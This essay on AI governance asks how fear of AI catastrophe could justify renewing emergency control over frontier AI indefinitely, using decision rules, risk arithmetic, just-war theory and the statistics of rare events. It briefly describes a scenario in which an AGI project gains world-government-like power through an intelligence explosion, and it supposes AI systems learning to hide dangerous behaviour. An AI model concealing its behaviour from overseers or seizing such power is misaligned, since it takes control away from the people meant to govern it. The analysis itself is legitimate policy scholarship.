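# How the fear of AI catastrophe can be used to extend emergency control indefinitely

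## What emergency control of AI is, and what handing it back would mean

Emergency control of AI is exceptional authority over who may build, run or release advanced AI systems, granted because of an acute danger and meant to end when that danger does. Nobody appears to hold such authority yet, though politicians and researchers have proposed similar arrangements.

Suppose that after a run of serious accidents, a group of parliaments sets up a council of nine people and gives it authority for two years over all frontier training, meaning the training of AI models at or beyond the level of the best existing ones. Nobody may start a large training run without the council's consent. The members are able and honest, and they sincerely promise to give the authority back. After two years without a disaster, the first renewal comes up. Three companies are waiting to train models far larger than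 any so far, and the ministry that would take over has a dozen people who understand the subject. One member proposes another two years. Her colleagues find it hard to object, because the council seems likelier than the ministry to prevent a catastrophe and two years is not long. But she could make the same argument at the fifth renewal, and after ten years the ministry would still not have learned the job, because the council had been doing it.

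### The terms

The council in this story is the *holder*, the person or body that exercises emergency control. A government office, a single national project, the leadership of a company or an international agency could also be the holder. An *extension* is a decision to keep emergency control for one more period, so each renewal is an extension. *Handover* is the return of emergency control to ordinary institutions, or its transfer to a successor. It need not abolish the powers. If the council passed all its licensing authority to the ministry, companies would still need permission, but from somebody whom voters can dismiss and courts can overrule.

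A rule can be strict without being emergency control. Drug regulators block products, and nobody expects them to disband once medicines are safe. An AI licensing law would be similar if a parliament passed it in the usual way, it allowed appeals, and it came with no promise to end. The line between regulation and emergency control is vague, and whoever held emergency powers could try to keep them by calling them ordinary regulation.

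An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could achieve. The second part includes futures in which people survive under a tyranny that nobody can ever remove, so a holder of emergency powers that never gave them up might cause one form of the catastrophe that those powers were meant to prevent.

An *acute risk period* is a limited time in which the chance of existential catastrophe is unusually high and after which people expect it to fall. Anyone who says that AI has created such a period is claiming both that the danger is high now and that it will be lower later. The case for *temporary* control needs both claims. If the chance of catastrophe will stay level for centuries, the danger may be just as real, but there will be no safer time at which to hand control back. The honest course would then be to argue for a permanent institution.

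Some people openly argue for permanent restrictions, and others can openly debate whether those restrictions are a good idea. Bad faith is a different problem. A holder of emergency control might know that the danger has passed but keep reporting it as a current threat in official reports because it enjoys the power or the budget. The familiar remedies for this are auditors, leaks, courts and a hostile press.

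A council that holds emergency control of AI may extend it again and again while sincerely intending to give it back. An auditor who read the council's papers would find no lie to expose, because the members believe what they say. Opponents would have no argument for permanent control to answer, because no one would have openly made one. For years the public could not tell this council from a dishonest one, since both would make the same announcements and cast the same votes.

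### Two senses of "handover"

In November 2026 the word "handover" was widely used in AI news in a different sense, to mean humans ceding control to AI. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had said earlier that month that a cure for cancer in exchange for losing "all agency and control" is a terrible sales pitch, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. The news site Axios then reported that executives were pushing back against a view, supposedly common inside Anthropic, that humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent systems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed this position in his newsletter, thezvi, under the name "Handoverism". He thought that Anthropic had no plan at all, rather than a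 plan to hand over decisions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied holding the view and called turning governance over to AI a terrible idea. He and Wang were rejecting a handover from people to machines. Here, handover means that a small group of people returns control to ordinary institutions or passes it to a successor, and it never means ceding decisions to AI systems. Somebody can consistently oppose the first kind of handover and insist on the second.

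The arguments do overlap, however. In the post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduced at length, Amodei wrote that people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He presented this as the old argument against autocracy and said that it applies word for word to government by AI. Taken strictly, it also counts against the invented council, since the council offers security. A defender of the council would answer that a lawful body with a two-year term is not an autocracy. That answer is fair at the first renewal but becomes weaker each time the term is extended.

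A holder could also use one sense of the word against the other. It might argue that ordinary institutions, under commercial pressure, would soon let AI systems make the decisions, so people who care about human control should leave the council in place. This is a real argument, and it needs evidence about what those institutions would do.

### Forms that control could take

The mildest form of emergency control is a state agency with a veto. Companies still own and build AI systems, but an official can stop them. The clearest example is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill by Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. It would set up a cabinet-level agency to review models and monitor frontier systems at every stage of their life cycle. The agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the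 destruction of any superintelligence, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. On paper, a veto is simple to hand back, because a legislature can repeal the law or let it lapse, and the agency has no models or data centres to give up.

A single national project would be harder to unwind. The state would build the most advanced AI itself and forbid everyone else to, much as the Manhattan Project gathered American work on the atomic bomb under one military command. Handing back control would then mean giving up the data centres, the secret research and the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), as well as legal powers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers could run the model, so a government that gave up its legal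 authority but kept the weights would give up little of its control.

A company far ahead of its rivals could end up in a similar position without anyone having granted it power, so the definition of emergency control fits a little loosely at first. It fits properly once the company argues that it must keep its systems to itself because it would be dangerous for others to have them, or once a government agrees to leave it in charge for that reason. Companies already set some of the rules themselves. Anthropic, for instance, has said that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on its successors, according to Phillips (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares AI A “National Emergency” On Senate Floor*.

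An international body could also hold control, either by building AI for its member states or by policing a halt. Common Dreams reported that Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, has called for an immediate stop to frontier training and a deal with China to extend the stop abroad. Such a deal would presumably need inspectors.

How much power any of these holders could be made to give back depends on how strong it is compared with everyone else. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short research note, works through the extreme case. The first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, has to decide who gets the final say over the AI's goals. The obvious default is the project's own governing board. Suppose the AGI sets off an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster until it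 far surpasses people. The project might then be able to automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building the same kind of AI. It would be a world government in practice, whatever its charter said. The project alone would decide whether to give up that power. Forethought notes that it "might choose to give power back to other actors", perhaps by publishing the model or passing the weights to political leaders.

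This scenario is speculative, as Forethought acknowledges. The note's conclusions are weakly held, and its author does not plan to take the work further. The scenario depends on AI progress being very fast, lasting a long time and staying inside one project. If progress were slower or more widely spread, a holder that refused to give up control would face rivals, judges and, as a last resort, the police. Still, the scenario shows how emergency control of AI differs from other emergency powers. A holder of advanced AI might come out of the emergency stronger than the state that appointed it, which does not usually happen to a general who takes command of a city during a flood.

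Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely of these forms to become a world government, because the company's own state starts out with far more hard power and can monitor and seize the company. A government project has no such authority above it at home, but other countries could still force it to share the weights by threatening war or threatening to cut off the equipment that chipmakers need. A consortium of governments would be harder to threaten, since it would have more hard power and fewer enemies and could contain the whole chip supply chain.

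Yet if one takes the world-government scenario seriously, Forethought favours a consortium of democracies, because the other members can resist if one turns authoritarian. That seems right, but the arrangement with the best internal checks is also the one that outsiders are least able to compel to hand back control. If the members agreed that it was too soon to let go, outsiders could do little about it.

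The note proposes making the arrangement explicitly interim. The members would bind themselves to renegotiate it after a set number of years, as the members of Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, once did. Forethought argues that designing a government for a world with AGI is very hard and that people will do it better later, after more thought and with AI's help. That may well be right, but a holder of emergency control could give the same reason, in almost the same words, for postponing the renegotiation.

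### Where things stand in December 2026

On 2 December 2026 Sanders told the Senate that AI is a national emergency. The speech changed no law. Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only the president can formally declare one under the National Emergencies Act. No vote followed, and his bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control which bills get votes, having won both chambers in the November midterms.

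Sanders allowed in the speech that the critics who call him an alarmist might be right. "But you know what? I would rather be safe than sorry," he said, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). This is a respectable reason to start a pause, but it sets no end date, and anyone deciding in 2036 whether to lift the pause could give the same reason for keeping it.

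The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. The ban falls outside the subject here because nobody is promising to hand anything back. The pause is much closer to emergency control. It would last until the new agency is running and has set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives that condition but no date. An earlier Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would similarly stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI.

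The advantage of ending a pause on an event is that the protection does not run out before the replacement is ready. But while the invented council has to hold a vote every two years and defend the result, a pause that waits for an event continues automatically, and whoever is responsible for the event can prolong the pause by being slow. Under the Sanders bill, much of that responsibility would fall to the agency, because the pause could not end until the agency finished its rules. The agency would probably also have a say in what the ban covers. The summary defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* observed that regulators would have to decide when improvement over a broad enough range becomes unacceptable.

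OpenAI's leaders have proposed something looser. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that progress past each new threshold of capability "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place", as Phillips reported. Some body would have to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient. If it could refuse any developer, and had got that power because of the danger, it would also hold emergency control, even if nobody called it that.

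The Trump administration has taken another course. On 4 October the president announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. An executive order in September had told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), which relied on Reuters for the remit, says the Force has 120 days to examine risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around the start of February 2027. The White House has published few details. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, drawing on media reports, describes a charter under which the group would consider whether AI laboratories should be legally required to report security breaches and attempts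 to get round safeguards.

These accounts don't mention any power to stop a training run or a release, so the Force is a study group and doesn't hold emergency control. Its chairman, Clayton, also stated the opposite worry from Sanders's, telling *The Wall Street Journal*, "The risk of not being first is high." A government could in principle use that worry, too, to justify taking exceptional authority over AI, in this case to speed up the work, and it could then cite a foreign rival at each renewal.

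As of early December 2026, no government appears to have formally declared an emergency over AI itself. On the day of Sanders's speech, the US government said in a statement on cyber defence that "SI advances do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Blaze Media, *Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems*, 2026). The nearest case is Japan's declaration of a national cyber emergency in October, which concerned cyberattacks, not who may train or release AI (Pritchard, *Japan declares a national cyber emergency*, 2026). *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that fear of catastrophic AI could make it normal for officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has occurred.

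There is no record of anyone holding emergency control of AI or refusing to give it up. What follows is a forecast based on the logic of the argument for extension, psychologists' findings about people who hold power, and how other kinds of emergencies have ended.

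## The argument that it is always too early to hand back control

The council member who asked for another two years could rest her case on four premises:

1. A catastrophe from advanced AI is still possible.
2. Whoever took over would run a greater risk of one than the present holder does.
3. Another period of control costs little compared with a catastrophe.
4. People can reconsider the decision when the period ends.

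The four premises imply only that the council should stay for another two years, so her colleagues can vote for the extension without believing that it should stay permanently. But if the premises are still true when those two years end, they support another extension, and then another. After twenty renewals the council has held power for forty years, even though its members only ever voted for two years at a time.

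Much of the argument's appeal comes from the fourth premise. An extension seems like a mistake that people can correct later, unlike a handover that ends in catastrophe. That is a good reason for caution at the first renewal. But reconsidering only helps if the council might reach a different decision, and a council that relies on the same four premises each time will keep extending emergency control.

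The argument can still be legitimate. If its premises are true at a given renewal, extending control is probably the right decision then. Anyone who wants control to end has to show that a premise is false or change conditions so that it becomes false.

### The arithmetic of one more year

The argument can also take the form of a rule:

**Extend if risk gap × loss > cost of the period.**

The *risk gap* is the chance of catastrophe in a period after handover, minus the chance in the same period under continued control. The rule compares handing over today with handing over a year from now. The successor is in charge from the second year onwards either way, so only the first year's risk differs. The rule weighs that difference against the harm of living under the holder for that year, which includes lost liberties, delayed inventions and any chance that the holder becomes impossible to remove.

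Suppose, using invented numbers, that a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units. The yearly chance of one is 0.5% while the council is in control and would be 0.8% under the ministry. A year of council control does 0.05 units of harm. Extending it for a year lowers the risk by 0.3 percentage points, which prevents an expected loss of 0.30 units, six times the harm it does. If the numbers stay the same, this calculation favors an extension every year.

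Over fifty years, the chance of catastrophe would be about 22% under the council and 33% under the ministry. Keeping the council in control would save roughly 11 units, while the yearly costs would total 2.5. On these numbers, permanent control is the better policy.

If the ministry hires and trains people so that the gap shrinks by a fifth each year, the first extension saves 0.30 units, the second 0.24 and the third 0.19. The ninth saves 0.0503, just over the cost, and the tenth would save 0.0403, so the council should hand over control after nine extensions. AI might be no safer by then than when the council took office. The yearly risk could still be 0.5% under the council, and it would be 0.54% under the ministry.

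Conversely, better safety methods might cut the council's yearly risk from 0.5% to 0.1% and the ministry's from 0.8% to 0.4%. AI would then be much less dangerous under either body, but the gap would still be 0.3 points, so the rule would still favour another year.

Under this rule, control ends when the gap between the current controller and its successor is small enough, even if some danger remains. At each renewal, the more useful questions would be how much worse the successor would do and whether anyone is working to improve it, though public debate would probably be about how dangerous AI still is.

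### Why a temporary emergency needs a safer time ahead

The case for temporary control depends on a safer time coming later, and writers on existential risk often predict that the danger from technology as a whole will eventually fall. They call the present a *time of perils*, after the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that many civilisations invent the means to destroy themselves and only some learn in time to limit their use. The time of perils is, in effect, a very long acute risk period. The philosopher Toby Ord takes a similar view in *The Precipice* (2020), which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

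David Thorstad (2022) argued in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that such high estimates of risk mostly weaken the case for preventing catastrophe, a point he developed in a later paper, *High risk, low reward*. His simplest model, taken from Ord, gives every century the same value, *v*, and the same chance of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which equals the value of four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% per century and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* adds only *f* × *v*, however high the risk was. Even removing all of this century's risk would add only one century's value, because the survivors would face the same danger in the next.

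Reducing risk becomes enormously valuable only if a safe period is close. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, starting from 20%. If the perils last two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1% per century, the cut is worth 16 centuries. If they last twenty centuries, it is worth less than half a century. He compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does and might do better to enjoy the time she has.

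The formula also works year by year, so it applies to the invented council. If the yearly risk stayed at the council's 0.5% for ever, humanity could expect about 199 more years. At the ministry's 0.8%, it could expect about 124. The 75 extra years would be a respectable argument for a permanent institution. But a holder that expects the danger never to pass can't also count billions of years of future generations as part of the loss, because on its own forecast those generations would almost certainly never be born.

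The holder therefore needs a reason to expect a safer time, and Thorstad finds the usual reasons weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but neither explains how wisdom would cut the risk far enough or soon enough. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner built a model in which richer societies spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that consumption creates the danger in this model, while most people who fear catastrophe blame technology, and that the model assumes societies spend their resources as well as possible. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but a few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop a superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth. Thorstad also points out that people usually think risk is high now because of new technology. Future technology will be more powerful, so the same reasoning might lead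 one to expect the risk to rise.

Not all of these doubts apply to the case for emergency control of AI, which depends on a narrower forecast. If researchers learned to build reliably safe AI systems, the AI emergency could end even though engineered pandemics remained a threat. That may happen, but a council that accepted the argument from more powerful technology could keep asserting the first premise for centuries.

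Thorstad sets aside one possible ending to the time of perils as too complicated for a single paper. Advanced AI might itself end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under one entity that could manage every existential risk. The world would then be safer because somebody had kept control permanently, so a holder of emergency control could not hand it back without undoing what had made the world safe.

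### Tiny chances of enormous losses

The loss of 100 units in the example was arbitrary, and the number of extensions the rule justifies depends heavily on it. If the loss is ten times as large, the rule justifies 19 one-year extensions, even though the gap still shrinks by a fifth each year. If it is a billion times as large, the rule justifies 101. By the last extension, the gap would be less than one in a trillion, and nobody could measure a difference that small between a council and a ministry.

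A loss on that scale is not unusual in the literature. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), a critique of how scholars study existential risk, cites a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He supposes a 1% chance that the future could hold 10⁵⁴ people. Cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would then be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives. If the rule includes stakes this large, almost any risk gap above zero would justify an extension, and almost no ordinary drawback could outweigh it.

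Philosophers call this problem *fanaticism*, where enormous stakes can override everything else even when multiplied by tiny probabilities. They often illustrate it with Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger tells Pascal that he is a wizard and offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the chance that he isn't, multiplied by so many happy days, comes to more than the wallet is worth. Most people would still keep the wallet, and they might also refuse a council that wanted another year of exceptional power for a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing catastrophe.

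The usual reply is that the danger from AI is far greater than one in a trillion. Ord thinks AI contributes more to existential risk over the next hundred years than any other hazard, so people who share his view don't need astronomical numbers to justify acting. Cremer and Kemp answer that this reply avoids the question of what to do about very unlikely dangers, and works for AI only if one trusts the estimates. They distrust Ord's estimate because it relies on a survey of machine learning researchers, and they consider the survey's value questionable.

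The reply is fair when people are deciding whether to take AI risk seriously. It gives much less support to an extension, because the total risk can be large while the difference in risk between the council and the ministry is tiny. Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe were 10% under the council and 10.0001% under the ministry. The risk would be high under either, but keeping the council would lower it by only one in a million. To justify an extension, the council would have to multiply that small difference by a very large loss, which would put it back in the wizard's position.

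One practical remedy is a cutoff below which decision makers ignore a chance. Cremer and Kemp suggest something similar, a threshold or a plausibility test, to keep researchers from chasing highly improbable events. For extensions, the cutoff would have to apply to the gap. In the example, ignoring any gap smaller than one in a thousand would end control after five extensions instead of nine, even though the benefit of each of the other four would have slightly outweighed the harm. Some philosophers would reject a cutoff for this reason and accept fanaticism, and Cremer and Kemp admit that there are good reasons for doing so.

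### Walzer's two tests

A different approach is to ask when a danger justifies suspending the ordinary rules at all. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political theorist Michael Walzer argued that a state may break the rule against deliberately killing civilians only in a *supreme emergency*, a phrase he borrowed from Winston Churchill. The danger must be both imminent and of "an unusual and horrifying kind", and the state must have no other reasonable way of averting it.

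Walzer thought a Nazi victory in Europe was horrifying enough, and that from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942 it was also close. Britain's only offensive weapon was its bombers, which at night could reliably hit nothing smaller than a fairly large city. He concluded, with evident discomfort, that British leaders could have been right to bomb German cities in those years if they honestly saw no alternative. He insisted that the people under the bombs still had their rights, and that the state overrode those rights and had to accept the guilt.

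Walzer also described how the supreme emergency exception can be misused, for example by invoking it too early. Churchill spoke of a supreme emergency in 1939, when he wanted to mine the waters of neutral Norway. The Allied armies had not yet fought a battle, and Walzer judged that the mining, when it came the next April, overrode the rules "at the first minute rather than the last".

The other misuse was to continue the bombing after the emergency had passed. By July 1942 Churchill himself acknowledged that Germany's losses in Russia and America's entry into the war had opened up other ways to win, but he still wanted the bombing to continue and grow. It went on until the spring of 1945, and included the raid on Dresden when the war was almost won. British bombing of cities killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and Walzer held that by far the greater number died after the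 supreme emergency was over. By then the defenders of the raids, who had once said that Britain would lose without the bombing, were saying that it would bring victory sooner and with fewer losses.

Refusing a company permission to train a model does far less harm than burning a city, so a government might reasonably take control of AI in circumstances that Walzer would not call a supreme emergency. His test of imminence is still useful because the extension rule has no similar requirement. A 0.5% yearly risk of human extinction is grave, but few people would call it imminent. The rule's arithmetic would therefore let the hypothetical council extend its control every year, even if the danger never became imminent.

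Walzer's theory was written to keep emergencies rare and short, but it has a large exception. Hendrickson observes in *In Defense of Realism* that Walzer reluctantly approved of nuclear deterrence, although it depends on a threat to kill millions of noncombatants. At the time, deterrence also looked as if it would last indefinitely. The study guide SuperSummary explains that Walzer had no other way of keeping the peace to offer, so he allowed deterrence as a kind of permanent emergency.

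Whoever controls AI could claim to be in the same position if a careless developer might cause a catastrophe at a few weeks' notice, because the danger would always be close. The comparison is fair, but it also shows the harm a permanent emergency can do. Cremer and Kemp note that nuclear weapons gave one person, the American president, the power to start a nuclear war. The same danger was also used to justify a new level of official secrecy, which they doubt did much to stop the weapons from spreading.

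Jeremy Waldron's *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, a later chapter on Walzer, considers whether an enemy could also appeal to the supreme emergency exception. With AI, a rival plainly could. If officials in Washington may keep exceptional powers because AI would be more dangerous in Chinese hands, officials in Beijing can keep theirs by arguing that it would be more dangerous in American hands.

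### Whether survival can outweigh an equal say

Part of the cost in the extension rule is political. While a council decides who may build AI, everyone else has less say over something that may affect them enormously. Supporters of democracy may think no reduction in risk could make up for this loss. Porter and Gibbons give the best philosophical reason to doubt this view in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*.

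Porter and Gibbons start from the American philosopher John Rawls, who asked which principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their place in society or which generation they would belong to. Rawls thought they would insist on equal political liberty, meaning an equal right to vote and equal access to office. Porter and Gibbons reply that the same people would care a great deal about existential risk, because they would have to be alive to benefit from political liberty and would not want earlier generations to have lived by principles that made extinction more likely.

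Porter and Gibbons give three reasons to doubt that democracies are always the best at reducing existential risk. Voters know little about complicated subjects, since one vote rarely makes enough difference to justify studying them. Voters also have little reason to think rationally about politics, and in some circles they lose friends by moderating a view. Politicians neglect distant dangers because they need to win the next election. Porter and Gibbons conclude that the people in Rawls's thought experiment would have a significant reason to drop the requirement of democracy. These people would allow societies to experiment with other systems, such as giving the better informed more political power or choosing legislators by lot.

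A holder of emergency control could easily overstate this reason. Porter and Gibbons say it is significant but not necessarily decisive, since they don't weigh every argument for democracy. They rule out autocratic and arbitrary government, and any system they would permit must still protect the other liberties and give people a fair chance at office. They also count permanent oppression as an existential catastrophe, so the chance that a holder never gives up control is another risk to weigh in their argument.

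Their main claim is also weaker than the one the holder needs. They say that nobody knows which political system would most reduce existential risk, and that people can't find out by observation, because a society that failed the test would not survive to report the result. If they are right, nobody knows whether the risk gap between the council and the ministry is positive, let alone that it is 0.3 points. An experiment also needs a comparison group and a date for judging the result. Porter and Gibbons say that a full account of experimentation would have to settle time frames for evaluation, among other things. One council with authority over all frontier AI, renewed whenever it seems too early to stop, has no comparison group and no final date.

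Cremer and Kemp dispute the low opinion of voters. They cite work suggesting that large and varied groups solve problems better than small groups of experts, and they point out that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely. Porter and Gibbons answer that crowds are wise only if their members reach a minimum level of competence, and doubt that voters do. But they do not deny that today's democracies perform better than today's authoritarian governments. They hope for a better system that nobody has tried yet. That hope is reasonable, but it lends little support to a real council's request for an extension.

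### Who decides what counts as the danger

All four premises depend on the meaning of "catastrophe", and Cremer and Kemp's most relevant objection here is about who gets to define it. Most people agree that human extinction would be terrible, but existential catastrophe also covers the permanent loss of what humanity could achieve, and people disagree deeply about what is worth achieving. Bostrom's definition includes never reaching the highest feasible level of technology. Cremer and Kemp observe that a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress would count as an existential catastrophe by that standard, and they doubt that many people would agree.

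Ord's plan is to make humanity safe first and then hold a *Long Reflection*, an unhurried discussion of what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp think he has the order wrong, because nobody can tell whether humanity's potential is safe before deciding what that potential is. An interim holder of AI control would face the same problem. If it promised to leave as soon as the world was safe enough for people to discuss the future freely, it would first have to decide for itself much of what they were supposed to discuss.

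Cremer and Kemp also fear that officials could use the threat of extinction to excuse almost any measure. Governments often use emergency powers to reassert their own authority, a habit that Cremer and Kemp call the *Stomp Reflex*. They cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where the executive had more emergency provisions, even after the researchers allowed for each disaster's size and severity. This correlation can't prove that the powers caused the deaths, and natural disasters may be a poor guide to AI, but it is a reason not to assume that more emergency power lowers the risk.

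Bostrom suggested that the world might one day need constant surveillance of everybody to stop individuals from using some devastating invention, and that in some scenarios the surveillance would have to be in place before anyone made the invention. That may be true, but it means suspending ordinary freedoms because of a danger that does not yet exist, which is acting even earlier than Churchill did in Norway.

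Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to judge which risks are worth taking, through deliberative assemblies and other means, because those citizens will bear the risks. This makes sense for decisions about extending emergency control, even if one shares Porter and Gibbons's doubts about voters. A council that defined catastrophe for itself could change the definition before each renewal. It might take power to prevent extinction and, ten years later, keep it to stop a cautious ministry from holding back technological progress.

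## Why a holder can rarely show that the danger has passed

Even if everyone agreed on what would count as a catastrophe, the council would still have to find out whether one remained likely. Its own work would make that difficult, because there would be no catastrophe whether the council had done its job well or there had never been any danger.

*Crisis Government's Legitimacy Paradox* (Slate, 2023) presents this as a gap in political theory. Theories of emergency government deal almost entirely with threats that are imminent or already present, and they rely on people approving the rule-breaking afterwards. In 1861, for example, Abraham Lincoln enlarged the American army without the consent of Congress, which approved the move a few months later, when nobody could doubt that there was a war. A government that acts on a forecast can't count on such approval. If it succeeds, the disaster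 never arrives, so nobody sees the emergency that was supposed to justify its powers.

Slate wants a theory that allows governments to act legitimately on foresight against existential risks, and he draws it from the Talmud's discussion of how to prevent a civilisation-scale catastrophe. He asks how a government may act before a disaster, but the same difficulty arises when the government has to decide whether to stop. Council members who thought they had prevented several catastrophes and critics who thought there had been none to prevent would both cite the same uneventful years as evidence.

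People feared that the millennium bug would make computers fail on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent enormous sums on repairs, and very little went wrong. People still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was exaggerated. They can at least compare countries, since by most accounts Italy did much less than the United States and also had few problems. If one council controlled all frontier AI, no one could make such a comparison, because there would be no frontier AI outside its control.

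### What people can learn from quiet years

Surgeons have a similar problem with complications that have not yet occurred. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave them a simple rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If a complication has not occurred in *n* operations, its risk per operation could still be as high as 3/*n*, at 95% confidence.

The rule gives the largest risk at which a clean record would not be surprising. If each operation has a risk *p* of a complication, the chance of *n* operations without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n* when *n* is more than about 30.

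For yearly risks, this means it would take 300 quiet years to show that the chance of catastrophe was below 1% a year, and 3,000 to show that it was below 0.1%. The approximation is a little too high for short records, but even by an exact calculation, the yearly risk could still be as high as 26% after ten quiet years.

That 26% is an upper limit, not an estimate. A council that said it could not rule out a one-in-four chance of catastrophe each year would be telling the truth but misleading the public. Other standard methods give much lower figures for the same ten years. A formula from the mathematician Laplace adds one imaginary disaster and one imaginary quiet year to the record, which gives a yearly risk of 1 in 12, or about 8%. Adding half of each gives 4.5%. Stratigery's *What To Do When Nothing Has Happened* describes a 2011 article by Raymond Freeman that collects 13 ways to assign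 a yearly frequency to a disaster that has never occurred, all with some mathematical or statistical motivation. A council that wanted another term could choose a method that gives a high number, and its critics could choose one that gives a low number, without either side cheating.

A decade without a catastrophe also does little to distinguish between the risk figures on which an extension depends. In the earlier example, the yearly risk was 0.5% under the council and 0.8% under the ministry. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is 95% at the lower risk and 92% at the higher. The ministry would have to run AI for about 375 years without a catastrophe before anyone could use this method to rule out a yearly risk of 0.8%.

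All of this assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year. That is roughly true of an operation that a surgeon repeats, but the AI systems of 2036 will probably differ greatly from those of 2027, so a long record might mostly concern systems that nobody uses any more. The record would also cover only the years under the council. The case for an extension depends on the risk gap, so it also requires an estimate of the risk under the ministry, which a record of quiet years under the council can't provide, however long it is.

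### The option that nobody tries

Decision theorists study a simple version of this problem called the *one-armed bandit*, after the slot machine. In each round, a gambler chooses between a sure payment and a machine whose odds she doesn't know. Suppose the sure payment is half a coin, and there is a 40% chance that the machine pays a whole coin every round and a 60% chance that it never pays. The machine is worth 0.4 coins a round on average, so a gambler with only one round should take the sure payment.

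With ten rounds, she should try the machine first. If it is good, she stays with it and wins ten coins. If it is bad, she wins nothing in that round and takes the sure payment in the other nine, for a total of 4.5 coins. She averages 6.7 coins this way, compared with five if she never tries the machine. But if she treats every round as her last, she will take the sure payment all ten times and learn nothing about the machine.

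The extension rule mistakenly ignores anything people would learn from a handover. A council could apply the rule honestly for decades and keep the ministry out because of a guess it made before the first renewal.

The council would reasonably reply that a catastrophe is much worse than a wasted round. To account for this, suppose that if the machine is bad, trying it once ends the game. Under this rule, trying it brings ten coins 40% of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of four, so she does better taking the sure payment every time. When one failure could be final, refusing to experiment can be the right choice, even though it means staying ignorant.

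Another drawback of a full trial of the ministry is that everyone would run the extra risk and almost certainly learn nothing they could use. A one-year trial would end without a catastrophe 99.2% of the time if the ministry is as risky as the council fears, and 99.5% of the time if it is exactly as safe as the council.

Trials would be more useful if they counted smaller failures in places where people can reverse a mistake. The ministry could license medium-sized models while the council continued to license the largest ones. The ministry could also write down its own decision on each application before seeing the council's, and outsiders could later compare both with how the models behaved. Even then, good judgement about medium-sized models might not carry over to the most powerful ones, and if the council refused a model, nobody would find out whether it would have been safe.

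### Hard to test, or impossible to refute

The council may still be right about the danger, because a claim that is very hard to test can be true. A belief is more worrying if its holders would keep it no matter what happened.

In July 1928 Stalin told the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party that the class struggle would grow sharper as socialism advanced, because the defeated classes would resist harder. He returned to the idea in 1937, when the state controlled nearly all industry and farming, and said that the more the Soviet Union succeeded, the more desperate its remaining enemies would become. He added that a real saboteur would do good work from time to time to avoid being caught. By that reasoning, even a factory that met its targets might have saboteurs in it. The secret police shot roughly 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938. When Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin in 1956,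 he complained that the mass terror had come after the old exploiting classes were gone.

Even a sincere council with none of Stalin's motives might reason this way, treating every incident as proof that AI is dangerous and every quiet year as proof that the systems have learned to hide what they are doing. The rules of probability don't allow both an incident and its absence to count as evidence of danger. Suppose the council is 50% confident that the danger is acute, and thinks the chance of an incident in a given year is 40% if it is right and 10% if it is wrong. An incident should then raise its confidence to 80%, and a quiet year should lower it to 40%. A council that would not lower its confidence at all after a quiet year has no grounds for raising it after an incident.

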